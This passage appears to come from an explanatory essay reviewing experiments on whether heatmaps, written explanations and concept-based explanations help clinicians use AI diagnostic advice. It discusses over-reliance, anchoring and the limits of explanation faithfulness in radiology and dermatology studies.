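The researchers created the errors by changing the AI's ratings, but the heatmaps may still have reflected its original assessment. If so, a radiologist could have noticed a mismatch. When an AI makes a mistake on its own, its heatmap shows the evidence for that mistake and may look quite convincing.

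In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) instead tested models with a built-in bias. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. A normal model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw its heatmaps. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between those two drops is not statistically significant, so the heatmaps protected clinicians little, if at all, from a biased model.

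In the chest X-ray experiment mentioned in the first section, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024; *Care to Explain?*) compared boxes around part of the image and similar past cases as explanations for an AI's advice. The AI and its boxes were simulated. When the advice was right, the 220 physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar cases.

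If these differences held for other AIs, showing physicians boxes would lead to better diagnoses than showing them similar cases whenever the AI was right more than 25% of the time. But the choice of explanation mattered much less than whether the AI's advice was right. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time with either kind of explanation.

### Does expertise protect people?

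Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when they saw only the AI's answer. It rose by 17.7 points with written explanations, but the difference between these two gains was not statistically significant. So there is no sign that explanations made the physicians more accurate, and no good evidence that they did harm.

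Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu, the lead author, explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If the AI persuaded one of them to change a diagnosis from eczema to psoriasis when the rash was really Lyme disease, their accuracy wouldn't change.

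The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Researchers classed people as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each picture would miss both of two pictures with wrong AI advice 78% of the time, and so could easily be classed as deferential.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

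In mammography, wrong advice could reduce the radiologists' accuracy much more, because they were usually right without it. The most experienced radiologists in both experiments followed wrong advice less often than beginners, but still often followed it. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps seemed to help beginners most, cutting the share of wrong ratings they followed from 41.7% to 20.0%. But each experience group had only two radiologists, so one person's habits could easily explain this result.

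Experts can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's answers and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that people get right.) The effect varied widely between individuals, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

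Heatmaps may be most helpful to people who know something about the task but aren't specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues. Marks on the image that explained the AI's advice significantly helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine, but radiologists improved only slightly, probably because they already knew where to look.

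### Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

People who give their own diagnosis first at least have something to compare the AI's answer with. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to see the AI's answer either before or after their first decision. Those who had started with the AI's answer then made a second decision without it, while the others made theirs after seeing it.

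Seeing the AI first made no significant difference to the accuracy of lay people or physicians after both decisions. It raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this was not significant either. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, with written explanations.

According to the preprint's summary, showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The abstract of the published version, on a Stanford publications page, states only that this order may lead to stronger anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer you see.

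The order made little difference to the six radiologists. Wrong ratings misled them in 36.1% of cases when the AI's rating came first and in 33.9% when it came second. So deciding first is not enough if people readily change their minds afterwards. But it does leave a record of the doctor's diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which a hospital can use to find out how often the AI changes a correct diagnosis.

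A heatmap can also do harm if people see it before the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of how people interpret X-rays, participants generally became less accurate when they saw the heatmap, then more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. A bright patch by itself may suggest that something is wrong there, even if the AI classifies the X-ray as normal.

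### Can people use a heatmap to check the answer?

Fok and Weld, whose review of explanation studies Müller discusses, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the AI's answer. A heatmap can sometimes do this. If the AI reports a fracture and the map highlights a thin line in the bone, the radiologist can check whether that line is a fracture. But if the AI reports pneumonia and the map highlights most of a lung, the radiologist still has to decide whether the cloudy area is pneumonia or something else.

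In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a heatmap misleads people. They had 85 doctors and medical students assess 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 20 with written explanations and 20 with both, in random order. Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was.

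Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. The differences appeared when the researchers separated the cases by whether the AI and its explanation were correct:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Reveals the error | Causes confusion |
| Explanation more correct | Makes the error convincing | Makes the right answer convincing |

Heatmaps made participants 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did across cases where the AI was right but the map highlighted the wrong area, or the AI was wrong but the map highlighted a medically sensible area.

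When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with the written explanations than with heatmaps. Yet they liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate, although all the AIs were equally accurate.

Heatmaps were more useful when combined with text. When the explanation and the AI were both right or both wrong, participants who saw a heatmap with text were more accurate than those who saw either one alone or no explanation. A written claim such as "fluid at the base of the left lung" is easier to check if the map also shows which area the AI used. But this benefit applies only to those cases, which make up half of the total, and doctors can't know in advance which cases they are.

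Checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with both kinds of explanation. The extra time may be worth it for a difficult X-ray, but not necessarily for thousands of routine ones if accuracy doesn't improve.

### Do concepts work better than regions?

People may find an answer easier to check if the explanation names what the model detected. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict whether an image contains certain concepts, then use only those predictions to choose a label. A model for skin diseases might first predict "plaque" and "scale". People can see these predictions and change them with sliders, which updates the label.

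In one study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards in a picture. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The table shows how accurately people played:

| | No explanation | Concepts shown |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

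The overall improvement is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that concepts can't make people perform worse. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Blackjack is also an unusually easy case, because anyone can add up the cards and see that the model has misread them. Few people can check a model's prediction of "plaque" on a photograph of skin.

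Changing the concepts did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. Correcting a concept usually didn't make the model's label more accurate, because the model weighted the concepts differently than people would.

In the other study, 12 skin experts each diagnosed ten photographs. All of them saw concepts and had sliders, and half also saw heatmaps. The six experts with heatmaps got 49 of 60 diagnoses right (81.7%), compared with 45 of 60 (75.0%) for the other six. With so few diagnoses, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09, again one-tailed). Both groups did better than the model, which was right about 70% of these photographs, but the researchers didn't measure how well the experts would have done without the model.

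Both studies used local explanations, so they don't show whether a global explanation, such as a TCAV score, would help a doctor with a particular patient. It might help indirectly. For example, a doctor who knows that a skin cancer model gives too much weight to rulers could be more careful with photographs that contain a ruler.

### A better decision is not a better understanding

The lay people in the skin cancer experiment made better decisions with the AI, but mostly because they followed a model that was usually right, which they could do without knowing why it was right. According to Zewe, they found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

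Understanding a model better can also lead people to make worse decisions. Suppose the pneumonia classifier that relied partly on a hospital's metal token correctly diagnoses a patient, and a faithful heatmap highlights the token. Kayser and colleagues would consider this a confusing explanation, and it might lead the doctor to reject the diagnosis. But for someone deciding whether to buy the system for a new hospital, the same heatmap could be the most useful one in the evaluation.

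A heatmap can also help people without being faithful to the classifier, so an improvement in diagnosis isn't evidence of faithfulness. For example, a program could highlight the areas where radiologists usually look, without using the classifier at all. This might help an inexperienced doctor find a fracture, but the doctor would learn nothing about the classifier. Müller found that deliberately distorting the maps often made little difference to people's performance, and that well-placed maps could even lead people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

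For clinical use, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends treating a heatmap as a reason to look again and never as reassurance. This makes sense because a second look can reveal a mistake even if the map is unfaithful, while reassurance is justified only if the map shows that the answer is right.

People who develop or test models have more use for the explanation itself. Müller describes studies in which AI experts worked with prototype tools that combined global explanations with heatmaps. They used the global explanations to find out what influenced the model in most cases, where it was right, and the heatmaps to investigate its errors. But some stopped looking for other problems once a few heatmaps suggested one, and they didn't always know whether it affected the rest of the dataset.
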